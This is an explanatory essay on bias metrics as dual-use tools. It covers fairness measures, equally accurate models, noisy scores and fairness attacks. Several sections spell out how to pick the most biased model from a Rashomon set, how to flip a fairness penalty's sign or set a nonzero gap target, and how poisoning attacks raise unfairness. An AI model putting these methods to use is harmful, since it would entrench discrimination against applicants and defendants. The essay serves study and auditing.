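# Bias metrics as dual-use tools: using the same measurements to reduce bias or to choose biased models

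## What a bias metric measures and how it can be misused

A bias metric is a rule for calculating, from an AI model's outputs, how differently the model treats groups of people. The groups usually differ by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law or the evaluator forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Researchers designed these metrics to help developers find and reduce unequal treatment. But a developer who can see which of several models treats women worst can choose that model as easily as avoid it.

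*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) defines a bias measure as a metric applied to a dataset. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. A bias score depends on the dataset as well as the formula, so the same formula can give different scores on two sets of CVs. The paper also distinguishes allocational harm, where a group gets less of something tangible such as jobs or loans, from representational harm, where a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out.

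### Metrics for decisions

Suppose a model reads job applications and either invites the applicant to an interview or doesn't. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an invitation and $A$ for the applicant's group. The statistical parity difference is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in another:

$$\text{SPD} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Zero means equal rates. The impact ratio divides the rate of the least favoured group by the rate of the most favoured one:

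$$\text{IR} = \frac{\min_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=g)}{\max_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=g)}$$

Here 1 means equal rates, and lower is worse. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source software library for testing models, calls these two measures the "demographic parity difference" and the "demographic parity ratio".

Neither formula takes any account of who was qualified. The Fairlearn guide borrows an example from the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, in which a company picks carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from the other, at the same rate. To put invented numbers on it, say each group has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the company hires 40 from each. In the first group all 40 are qualified. In the second only 20 are. The statistical parity difference is 0 and the impact ratio is 1, which looks perfect, yet a qualified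 person in the second group had half the chance of a job. The true-positive-rate gap picks this up, because it compares only people who deserved the favourable decision ($Y=1$):

$$\text{TPR gap} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

In the example, it is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. But the evaluator now needs a reliable record of who was qualified, and according to Fairlearn, these labels may be of little use if past decisions were biased.

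### Metrics for language models

Evaluators often look for bias in the probabilities a language model assigns to words. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, a 2021 survey by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, gives an example from BERT, an early Google language model. For the blank in "___ is a doctor", BERT assigns "He" a probability of 0.615. Part of that probability may have nothing to do with doctors, because such models tend to assign "He" a higher probability than "She" in general. One of the metrics in the survey corrects for this.

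Each item in CrowS-Pairs, a dataset written by crowd workers, is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which expresses a given stereotype. The evaluator computes the probability the model gives to the words the two sentences share, and counts how often it is higher for the stereotyped sentence. StereoSet works similarly but adds meaningless completions, so that a model can't look fair merely by being bad at language. An ideal model on StereoSet always ranks meaningful completions above meaningless ones and favors the stereotype exactly half the time. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) combines a set of stereotypes with many identities and compares the model's perplexity on the resulting sentences, which is roughly a measure of how improbable each sentence is under the model.

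Other tests have the model answer questions. The best-known set is BBQ, which targets biases against protected groups in the English-speaking United States. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists it alongside StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. A question might describe two people without saying which of them stole something, and then ask who the thief was. A model that names one of them anyway, and keeps naming the member of the same group across such questions, is answering from a stereotype.

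The decision metrics can also be used on language models. For example, in BiasInBios a model guesses people's professions from their biographies, and researchers usually measure the gap in true positive rate between men and women. The sentence tests don't necessarily predict unfair decisions of this kind, and the metrics often give conflicting results.

### One ranking, two employers

Take three invented hiring models that are equally accurate overall and differ in whom they select.

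| Model | Selected from group a | Selected from group b | Statistical parity difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 4 points | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 42% | 21% | 21 points | 21/42 = 0.50 |

An employer who wants to treat the groups alike chooses Model 1, while one who wants few people from group b chooses Model 3. Both run the same test, use the same column of results, and give up no accuracy. If 1,000 people from group b apply, the first employer invites 360 of them and the second invites 210.

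Without the metric the second employer would have had to guess, because on accuracy the three models look the same. That also supplies a ready excuse: asked why they chose Model 3, they can truthfully answer that no other model was more accurate. (Models 2 and 3 both fall below 0.80, the warning line in the "four-fifths rule" of US employment regulation.)

Comparing candidate models is an ordinary use of bias metrics. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2024) says an auditor might use a metric to check a model against a threshold or to choose between several models, and it judges metrics by how well they rank models. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024), a review of 146 papers, observes that results may guide policies for releasing and deploying models. Yet 47% of the papers reviewed mention no intended use for the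 metric they propose.

The review also points out that people differ in what they can do about a bad score. A developer can retrain, delay or withdraw the model, and a regulator can fine the developer or ban the system. A job applicant can perhaps refuse to take part. So whoever runs the system often has the most options, and if they want the biased model, applicants can do little about it even if they learn of the score.

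### Dual use and four misuses

In European Union trade law, "dual use" refers to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. Little language research fits that definition, so *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were made without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended harms, such as those from a translation system that handles gender badly, and work whose main purpose is already harmful.

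Their 2022 survey of people in the field suggests that many worry about misuse but fewer act to prevent it. Of the 48 who completed it, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, while 31.8%, the largest share, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Respondents also rated how open their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Work on ethics scored 4.1, second only to applications at 4.3, and the harms they listed for it included "ethics washing" and oppression. The sample is tiny (an area needed only three answers to appear in the results), and people already interested in misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey. Still, some researchers in ethics think their own work is among the easiest to misuse.

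For bias metrics there are four misuses worth keeping apart, because they require control over different things.

The second employer selected the biased model. Doing so takes no skill in machine learning, only a few candidate models and a bias score for each. This is called adverse selection of a model, which means choosing a model because it scores as more biased, or knowingly keeping it when a less biased one is available.

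Training a model to be more biased requires access to the training process. A developer can adjust a model to lower its bias score, and someone else can raise the score by reversing the sign of the same signal. *Mitigating Bias for Question Answering Models by Tracking Bias Influence* (2023) acknowledges that a user could turn its method into a bias amplifier by "taking a negation". *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) acknowledges that much simpler techniques could also be inverted to increase bias, and adds that the inverted version might be scientifically useful as a test for misuse.

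Selective reporting changes what other people learn about a model without changing the model itself. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two forms. In one, the reporter keeps a single metric and adds or drops protected attributes until the result looks acceptable. In the other, the reporter keeps the attributes fixed and tries different metrics until one gives a good score.

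Fairness labels affect which model people choose, even when the labels are false. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants chose between a fair investment model and one that gave men and women unequal returns. With no label, 38.0% chose the fair model. When a label correctly marked the biased model as unfair, 54.2% chose the fair one, though nearly half still chose the biased one. When the label was on the fair model instead, only 25.4% chose it, so the false label shifted choices nearly as much as the true one.

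The last misuse is deploying a model despite a known bias, which requires no technical step beyond the measurement. An organisation tests its system, learns that it disadvantages a group, and keeps using it, perhaps because a replacement costs money. This doesn't fit the definition from Kaffee and colleagues well, because the organisation may have no malice, but the lack of malice doesn't reduce the harm to the people it turns away.

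Not every such deployment is a misuse. *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) argues that a biased model can be useful in limited settings if its users understand the bias and allow for it, and if experts have checked that the model suits the setting and have a plan for mitigation. An employer who keeps Model 3 and tells nobody about the 0.50 meets none of these demanding conditions.

### What researchers have warned about their own metrics

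Researchers have mostly discussed the misuse of bias metrics in the ethics statements that now end many papers in this field. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) presented ways for an attacker to make a model less fair. Its ethics statement says that such tools could damage systems already in use if they were "in the wrong hands", but that publishing them raises awareness and motivates other researchers to build defences.

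In a 2021 survey, Delobelle and colleagues worried that people would treat a good score "as proof or as insurance" that a model is unbiased, when most metrics are indicators at best. They also asked whether someone could conceal a bias by picking the right test sentences. Dev and colleagues recommended documenting metrics carefully, but worried that this might make a metric seem more valid than it is.

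Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) raise a third concern in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They worked on hate-speech detectors, which can wrongly flag a harmless sentence because it contains a word like "Muslim" or "woman". Their method measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the rest of a sentence when it processes each word. A narrow spread marks a word the model relies on heavily, so the method also produces a list of the terms most likely to cause bias. In a discussion of "dual-use considerations", they discourage building new models on that list alone. They also say they can't rule out that someone will run the method on other data to profile vulnerable groups, though they think this is unlikely. This is an early use of the phrase "dual-use" in work on bias, but the concern is misuse of the list, and they don't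 discuss a buyer who uses the bias score to find a more biased model.

*Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023) presents a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for auditing bias. It warns that a malicious person could use its techniques to bias a model's predictions or to make a model look less biased than it is. It explains that the second is possible because small changes in wording alter the results, so someone could assemble a benchmark that is presented as a bias audit but contains only easy items. *BEADs* (2024), another bias benchmark, mentions the risk of malicious misuse in one general sentence and then calls for independent audits.

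*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) studies groups of language models that work together. It releases a new bias metric and a prompt that makes models behave in a biased way, and acknowledges that a malicious actor could copy the prompt into a working product. It defends publication on the grounds that anyone could write such a prompt in minutes, whereas measuring bias is harder and a public metric makes audits cheap. This seems to justify releasing the prompt, but it is less reassuring about the metric. If measurement is the harder problem, the metric is also more useful than the prompt to someone who wants to find the most biased system.

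The November statement, in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), concerns an honest mistake. Some researchers try to locate bias in particular components of a language model, called attention heads, and switch those off. The paper found that this can damage the model's ability to write, and that the damage can lower its measured unfairness. A practitioner who looked only at the metric might therefore release a broken model, believing it was fairer. The paper is explicit that its findings are not a reason to stop measuring bias.

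None of these statements describes the simplest case, in which a practitioner measures several finished models and deploys the most biased. This is possibly because the research on attacks is about outsiders who tamper with somebody else's system, and a person who only chooses a model doesn't tamper with anything. The reply about awareness also fits the outsider better, since a developer who has read about an attack can watch for it. If the developer wants the biased model, knowing about the bias is what lets them choose it. The 2024 review by Delobelle and colleagues states unusually openly the assumption behind all this work, that "some individuals or organizations" will want to measure discrimination and reduce it.

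## How a developer can pick the most biased of several equally accurate models

The employer who chose Model 3 gave up no accuracy, because the three models in the example were assumed to be equally accurate. In practice, a developer who trains several models for one task will usually find some that are about equally accurate but treat groups quite differently.

### Why equally accurate models differ in bias

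Accuracy is an average over everyone the model judges, so it doesn't show whom the mistakes affect. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a program that sorts pictures into ten equally common classes and is right 94% of the time. It might be right 94% of the time on every class, or always right on nine classes and right only 40% of the time on the tenth. Accuracy can also vary in this way between groups of people.

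People near the borderline make large differences cheap. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. Refusing someone with a 90% chance is usually a mistake, but refusing someone with a 52% chance is a mistake only slightly more often than approving them. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, put a price on this. If $p$ is a person's true chance of repaying and there are $N$ people, reversing the best decision for that person lowers expected accuracy by

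$$\frac{|2p-1|}{N}$$

The price is 0.8/N for the person with a 90% chance and 0.04/N for the person with a 52% chance.

Suppose the lender's applicants divide equally into two groups, their chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the lender normally approves everyone above 50%. If the lender instead refuses everyone in one group whose chance is between 50% and 60%, that group's approval rate falls by ten points, but overall accuracy falls by half a point. This is because the reversed decisions affect a twentieth of all applicants and are, on average, ten percentage points less likely to be correct. If the lender instead approves everyone in that group between 40% and 50%, the group's approval rate rises by ten points and overall accuracy falls by the same half point.

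Equally accurate models can differ in bias without anyone planning it, because training involves random steps and each run can produce a model that classifies borderline cases a little differently. Forde and colleagues trained 50 copies of CheXNet, a model that detects signs of disease in chest X-rays. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that here affected only the order in which the model processed the images. The researchers measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. For every condition they examined, the AUCs of the best and worst copies differed by at most 0.0227. Yet the gap in true positive rate between men and women varied by as much as 0.2258 across the copies for a single condition.

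Some of that spread is probably noise. The researchers included any condition with more than 50 test cases for each sex, and with so few cases the standard error of one model's gap can reach ten points. They tested all the copies on the same X-rays, which removes some but not all of the noise from comparisons between them. Also, the true positive rate depends on the threshold between "sick" and "healthy", which differed for each copy, while AUC doesn't. So the 50 copies differed in more than fairness. Still, changing only the order of the images changed the measured gap a lot and the usual measure of performance very little.

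### Searching the set of good models

Researchers call all the models that do a task about equally well the set of good models, or the Rashomon set. The second name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 named the effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, define the set relative to a benchmark $\tilde f$, such as the credit score a bank already uses:

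$$\mathcal{R} = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{loss}(f) \le (1+\delta)\,\text{loss}(\tilde f)\}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ contains the models the developer is willing to consider, the loss is the average size of a model's errors, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. With $\delta = 0.01$, a model qualifies if its loss is at most 1% higher than the benchmark's.

Other authors add a fixed amount to the benchmark's error rate instead of a percentage of that rate, which can be much looser. If the benchmark is wrong about 30 people in 100, a tolerance of 1% of its error rate allows 30.3 mistakes per 100 people, while a tolerance of one percentage point allows 31.

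The developer then needs a measure of disparity. One that Coston and colleagues use is the statistical parity difference, with average scores in place of yes-or-no decisions. There are two problems to solve:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \text{disparity}(f) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \text{disparity}(f)$$

The same method finds both the minimum and maximum difference between the groups' averages, because maximizing a quantity is the same as minimizing its negative. To search for the maximum instead of the minimum, the developer subtracts the averages in the opposite order and keeps the same limit on error.

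The method works by attaching a price, $\lambda$, to any loss above the limit, which I'll write as $\epsilon$ here:

$$\text{disparity}(f) + \lambda\,(\text{loss}(f) - \epsilon)$$

For a fixed penalty on errors, minimizing this sum is close to an ordinary training problem in which some examples count more than others. The method trains a model, raises the penalty if the model makes too many errors or lowers it if the model makes fewer than allowed, and repeats. It ends with a single model, or a random mixture of two, that is close to the best available.

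A well-meaning developer usually wants the model with the smallest absolute disparity rather than the lowest signed value, because the lowest signed value might be a large gap in the other direction.

Measuring the disparity correctly can be harder than minimising it. A lender can see whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues studied this problem using 7,414 applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which led to a loan, and simulated the missing outcomes. When they evaluated models only on applicants who received loans, the disparities looked smaller than they were among all applicants. A developer who tests on past customers may therefore underestimate a model's bias, whether they want the least biased model or the most biased one.

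### How wide the range was for COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Coston and colleagues used data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to test whether other models could perform as well as COMPAS with a smaller racial gap.

COMPAS uses up to 137 pieces of information about a defendant, most of which aren't public. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on just age and number of prior offences. Earlier work had found that models this simple perform about as well as COMPAS. The researchers trained their models on half the data, with a loss tolerance of 1% of COMPAS's training loss, and measured disparities on the other half. On that other half, the models at both ends of the range had a loss comparable to COMPAS's.

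The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, with standard errors in brackets.

| Defendants compared | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (statistical parity) | −0.060 (0.004) | 0.120 (0.007) | 0.194 (0.013) |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 (0.005) | 0.125 (0.012) | 0.156 (0.016) |
| Those who did not | 0.044 (0.005) | 0.117 (0.009) | 0.174 (0.016) |

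A high score is bad for the defendant, so a positive number means harsher predictions for Black defendants. Across all defendants, models about as good as COMPAS ranged from 6 points more lenient towards Black defendants to 12 points harsher. Zero is inside that range, so equal average scores were available at almost no cost in performance. In the other two rows even the lowest value is above zero. A developer could shrink the gap between Black and white defendants who had the same outcome, but couldn't close it with these models and this tolerance. (People still dispute which of these gaps COMPAS ought to close.)

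COMPAS is above the top of the range in every row. This is possible because the set contains only models built from age and prior offences, so COMPAS needn't belong to it. For all defendants, COMPAS exceeds the top of the range by 0.074, about five times the standard error of the difference if one treats the two estimates as independent. For defendants who reoffended, the difference is 0.031, about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it.

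Someone who wants a biased model can use the range to see how much bias they can get before performance suffers. With these simple models, they can get up to 0.120. They would also see that keeping COMPAS would give them more bias.

An auditor can use the same numbers to test a developer's claim that a gap was unavoidable. The 0.194 alone isn't enough to test it, since any accurate model might have produced a gap that large. The range shows that comparable models had much smaller gaps, so the developer can't easily argue that good predictions required this one. But a score at or above the top of the range is weak evidence of intent, because the developer of COMPAS may never have looked for a disparity.

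The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and the researchers assumed that time spent in jail before release had no effect on reoffending. The range also depends on which models are considered, and adding more kinds can only widen it. An auditor with two pieces of information per defendant may therefore find a narrower range than a vendor with 137. The fairer models the auditor finds do exist, but the vendor may have been able to choose models that were fairer or more biased than any the auditor found.

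For very simple models, a developer can list the whole set of equally accurate models instead of searching for the least and most biased ones. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura did this in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022), using ProPublica's data and models with at most three if-then rules. Their program found 23,354 models in under 18 minutes on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. They call the interval between the lowest and highest bias scores the "unfairness range". A developer with such a list can find the model at either end of this range by sorting the list by bias score.

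A tight tolerance can also leave a developer little freedom. Among the listed models within one percentage point of the best model's error, the lowest racial gap in positive predictions was 0.10. Reducing it to 0.02 took a tolerance of seven points, a substantial loss of accuracy. Coston and colleagues found that logistic regression could achieve equality with almost no loss of accuracy, but developers shouldn't expect this from every type of model.

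According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), listing every equally accurate model is generally intractable for larger models, so researchers often sample the set or search it for models with a particular property. The same paper describes large sets of equally good models as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. Biased decisions in these tasks often do serious harm.

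### A deliberate search against a random pick

Dai and colleagues asked how much fairer a model they could find by searching for fairness than by picking a good model at random. They count each possible assignment of yes-or-no decisions to the people in a dataset as a model, so $N$ people give $2^N$ models. A model is good if its expected accuracy is within a tolerance of the best possible.

Their search starts from the most accurate decisions. It then narrows the gap by reversing borderline decisions, which reduces accuracy the least, until the gap closes or the accuracy loss reaches the allowed limit. For comparison, they drew 950 models at random from the same set. They also trained logistic regressions with randomly varied settings, which is closer to what a company might do.

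The experiments used three standard datasets: German Credit (1,000 people), Adult (46,443) and Heritage Health (184,308). The disadvantaged group was women in the first two and people over 60 in the third. In German Credit and Heritage Health, the deliberate search removed the whole gap in favourable predictions while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In Adult, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random models were much less fair at the same tolerance for lost accuracy.

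Picking the fairest of several random models gave mixed results. On the German Credit dataset, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 models would cut the gap by about 46%. On the Heritage Health dataset, random picks from the full set did little to reduce the gap, though the logistic regressions did better.

The researchers searched only for fairer models, but their formula for lost accuracy gives good reason to think that a search for more biased ones would work about as well. Refusing people just above the approval cutoff loses as much accuracy as approving people equally far below it, so widening a gap should lose about as much accuracy as narrowing it if each group has similar numbers of people on both sides of the cutoff. Doubling a gap changes it by the same amount as closing it, so if giving up half a point of accuracy is enough to close the gap in German Credit, it might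 well be enough to come close to doubling it. This is an inference, and it could fail for a group that has few approvals left to lose.

A randomly chosen accurate model is far from the fairest one, and by the same reasoning it is probably far from the most biased. Someone who wants an extreme model is therefore unlikely to get one by luck. A bias metric lets them find one, which they couldn't easily do otherwise.

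In practice, the search would be less effective at either reducing or increasing bias. Many of the models in this theoretical set could never result from ordinary training, and the researchers had to estimate the true probabilities that define the set. The half-point figure is best read as what is possible in principle.

A weaker search still takes little compute. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeatedly retrained three common types of model on credit and housing data and tracked the smallest gap between groups found so far. After about 60 models, each new one reduced that gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. If the runs are independent, the chance that the next model has a smaller gap than all $t$ before it is $1/(t+1)$, which is below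 2% after 60 runs. The chance that it has a larger gap than all of them is the same.

Hays and colleagues wanted to help firms show a court that they had searched hard enough for a fairer model, since US law may require this search. Their main result is a rule for deciding when further retraining is no longer worth the cost. The rule works for any score between 0 and 1, so in principle someone looking for the most biased model could reverse the scale and use it too.

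Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, have tried to make the search for fairer models easier. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, they recommend that lenders compare different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them, because this suits organisations with few resources. They demonstrate this on US mortgage data from 2021.

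*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) is about organisations that train models together without pooling their data. In its demonstration, 50 models have nearly equal overall accuracy, and each participant can compare their accuracy and disparity on its own data, then choose the one it prefers. The demonstration treats lower disparity as better, but a participant could use the same comparison to choose a model with higher disparity.

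*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that it is easy to find equally accurate models but hard to find a specific one. So a developer can almost always find a model that is somewhat less biased than the first one they trained, and presumably one that is somewhat more biased, even if they can't find the least or most biased model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that interested parties can exploit the choice among accurate models to pick whichever one suits them.

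### What happens when nobody measures

A developer who doesn't measure bias still has to choose a model, and that choice affects groups differently. Forde and colleagues illustrate this with three models for detecting skin cancer from an earlier survey.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

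Most people in the survey chose A1 as the fairest model, even though it has the largest gap, apparently because it was the most accurate overall. Forde and colleagues ask what would happen if the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A2 might then be better, because it is more accurate for women and so might miss fewer cancers. Overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between the models, because it counts missed cancers and false alarms together.

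The researchers show that the metric could determine which of their 50 X-ray models a hospital uses, but not how often it does, because they didn't observe anyone choosing among the models. Their experiment also suggests that choosing by AUC alone would make the size of the gap between men and women nearly random, because the models differed so little in AUC.

Choosing at random among equally accurate models isn't neutral, because the average model may itself be biased. Suppose an employer has 20 equally accurate hiring models whose real gaps between groups are normally distributed, with a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 3. An employer who picks without measuring gets a gap of 12 points on average. One who knows the real gaps gets about 6.4 points on average by picking the lowest, or about 17.6 by picking the highest. In this example, measurement can lower or raise the expected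 gap by the same amount, about 5.6 points.

COMPAS is a warning against assuming that a model is safe because nobody measured its bias. Its gap was larger than any that Coston and colleagues could deliberately produce with their simple models. If an employer deliberately chooses a biased model, outsiders can't tell it from one chosen by accident. This is why legal scholars worry about "masking", the hiding of intentional discrimination behind a seemingly neutral system.

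### Choosing on noisy scores

No employer knows the real gaps. They have to estimate them from a sample, and samples are often small. With 200 people per group and selection rates near 35%, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

or about 4.8 points. A model with no real gap at all could easily score five points in either direction.

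Picking the highest of many bias scores makes sampling error a bigger problem, because that score probably reflects chance as well as a large gap. In the following example, the employer tests each of the 20 hiring models on 200 people per group.

| How the employer chooses | Gap measured in the test | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| Without measuring | none | 12.0 points |
| Lowest score of 20 | 1.4 points | 9.0 points |
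| Highest score of 20 | 22.6 points | 15.0 points |

The real gaps have a variance of 9 (3 squared) and the noise has a variance of about 23, so about 28% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the models. The chosen model scores about 10.6 points away from the average, but its real gap is only about 3 points from the average.

The employer who wants equality gets a model that is much more biased than its score indicates, while the one who wants bias gets a model that is much less biased than its score indicates. With 2,000 test subjects per group, the chosen models' real gaps would be about 7 and 17 points, so a better test helps both employers equally. These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent. If all the models judge the same people, they share some of the error, which doesn't affect their ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than these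 figures imply.

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) gives the name "D-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, to choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when it may not be fair in use. This can be an honest mistake or a deliberate deception. The name comes from p-hacking, where a scientist analyses data in different ways until a result looks statistically significant.

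Researchers trained four types of model to have small gender gaps, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.08%, against 9% to 11% for the others. But on one of the ten divisions its gap was only 6.74%, the smallest of the four. A developer who had tried only that division would have chosen logistic regression, believing it was the best type. The same thing happened with German Credit data, where logistic regression had the largest average gap, 9.22%, but a gap of only 0.80% on its best division. Each German Credit test set had only 200 people, so swings of several percentage points are expected.

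More data of the same kind won't help if the model is then used on different people. Black and colleagues also trained models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69% to 30.63%. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the smallest gap in the county at 1.02%, but its gap rose to 5.94% in the rural area, where another type of model had a smaller gap.

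Chance can also make a disparity appear where there is none. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, corrects an error of this kind in its first version. That version compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same test. The gap between groups was 2.4 times as large, which looked like discrimination. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so almost all of the apparent effect came from the number of groups.

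Bias is hardest to measure in small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a paper on medical AI, reports that the ability to detect real differences fell sharply as subgroups became more specific. It also cautions against taking a statistically significant result in a small subgroup at face value.

Searching for a less discriminatory model can still be useful. In the tests in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), some reductions in disparity held up on new data and others didn't. Even a search that reliably reduced disparity could miss the model that later proved least discriminatory. A search for the most biased model can presumably fail to find it for the same reason.

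If noise misleads an employer who is looking for the most biased model, they end up with one that is less biased than they hoped, which is good for applicants. But an employer who is looking for the fairest model and is misled may stop looking and tell applicants and regulators in good faith that the model is fair.

Black and colleagues recommend that developers test fairness as carefully as they test accuracy, for example by averaging over several divisions of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also suggest that developers commit in advance to how they will test, which limits their freedom to pick a lucky score. But averaging helps anyone who wants to know a model's real gap. In the Boston data, it would have shown that logistic regression was the most biased type of model, which a well-meaning lender could have used to avoid it and a lender looking for bias could have used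 to choose it.

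## Using bias measurements to make a model more biased

An employer who picks the most biased of 20 hiring models is limited to the gap that model has. Someone who controls the training can produce a larger gap by making a wide gap one of the training objectives.

### Changing a sign in the training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, $\theta$, to make some quantity as small as possible. Normally that quantity is the loss, $L(\theta)$, which measures the model's errors. A developer who also wants equal treatment can add a measure of bias, $B(\theta)$:

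$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda B(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much bias counts relative to errors during training. At $\lambda = 0.5$, reducing the gap by one point offsets up to half a point of extra loss, while at $\lambda = -0.5$, increasing the gap by one point does.

Suppose the three hiring models from the first example all have a loss of 0.15. Their totals are below, and the model with the lowest total is selected.

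| Model | Gap | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.255 | 0.150 | 0.045 |

Real training works the same way, except that it compares slightly different versions of one model. Each step moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L - \lambda \nabla B$, so changing the sign of $\lambda$ reverses the bias term without changing the accuracy term. A team that can train the fairer version can therefore train the more biased one with the same data and code.

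If $B$ is the absolute gap, the minus sign widens whichever gap the model already has, which may favour the wrong group from the developer's point of view. Using a signed difference avoids this. The developer can also choose a target $t$ and penalise $(\text{SPD} - t)^2$, where SPD is the statistical parity difference. With $t = 0$, training pushes the model towards equal rates, and with $t = 0.2$, towards a gap of 20 points. Neither penalty has a negative weight, so an inspector who looked only for a reversed sign would miss the nonzero target.

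### Attacks through the training data

An outsider who can't change the objective may still be able to slip examples into the training data, an attack called data poisoning. Earlier poisoning research mostly studied attacks on accuracy, but *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* targeted fairness. It suggests that an attacker might profit from biased loan decisions, or might want to make a government agency's model look unfair in order to discredit it.

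In the paper's "influence attack", the attacker chooses the added examples to maximise

$$L_{adv} = \ell_{acc} + \lambda\,\ell_{fairness}, \qquad \ell_{fairness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)\,d(x_i)$$

Here $\ell_{acc}$ measures errors, $z_i$ is person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is its average, and $d(x_i)$ is how far the person falls on the favourable or unfavourable side of the model's decision boundary. The fairness term is large when one group falls mostly on the favourable side. The researchers took this term from earlier work on fair classifiers, where it served as a constraint to limit bias. Their attacker wants both terms to be high, which would make the model less accurate as well as less fair, but an employer who wants a biased model would usually prefer it to stay accurate.

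The paper's other method, the "anchoring attack", places misleading examples close to real people from the same group, which shifts the decision boundary in favour of the advantaged group. This method does not use a bias formula.

The researchers tested both attacks on German Credit, ProPublica's COMPAS data and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. They measured the statistical parity difference and the gap in true positive rate. The influence attack worsened these measures the most, and the anchoring attack beat an earlier fairness attack in most cases. An attack designed only to damage accuracy was very good at that but poor at increasing bias. So an attacker needs to target fairness specifically, but the success of the anchoring attack suggests that knowing people's groups and outcomes may be enough to do it.

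Raising $\lambda$ increased the bias, most clearly when the attacker added as many examples as the clean dataset contained. Few outsiders could add that many examples to a bank's records. When the attacker added one example for every ten clean ones, changing $\lambda$ had a subtler effect.

The researchers defended publication by arguing that it raises awareness and that such attacks help make fairness robust. They also asked whether existing defences against attacks on accuracy would work against attacks on fairness. Later work gives reasons to doubt this, because an attacker can make a model less fair while leaving its accuracy nearly intact.

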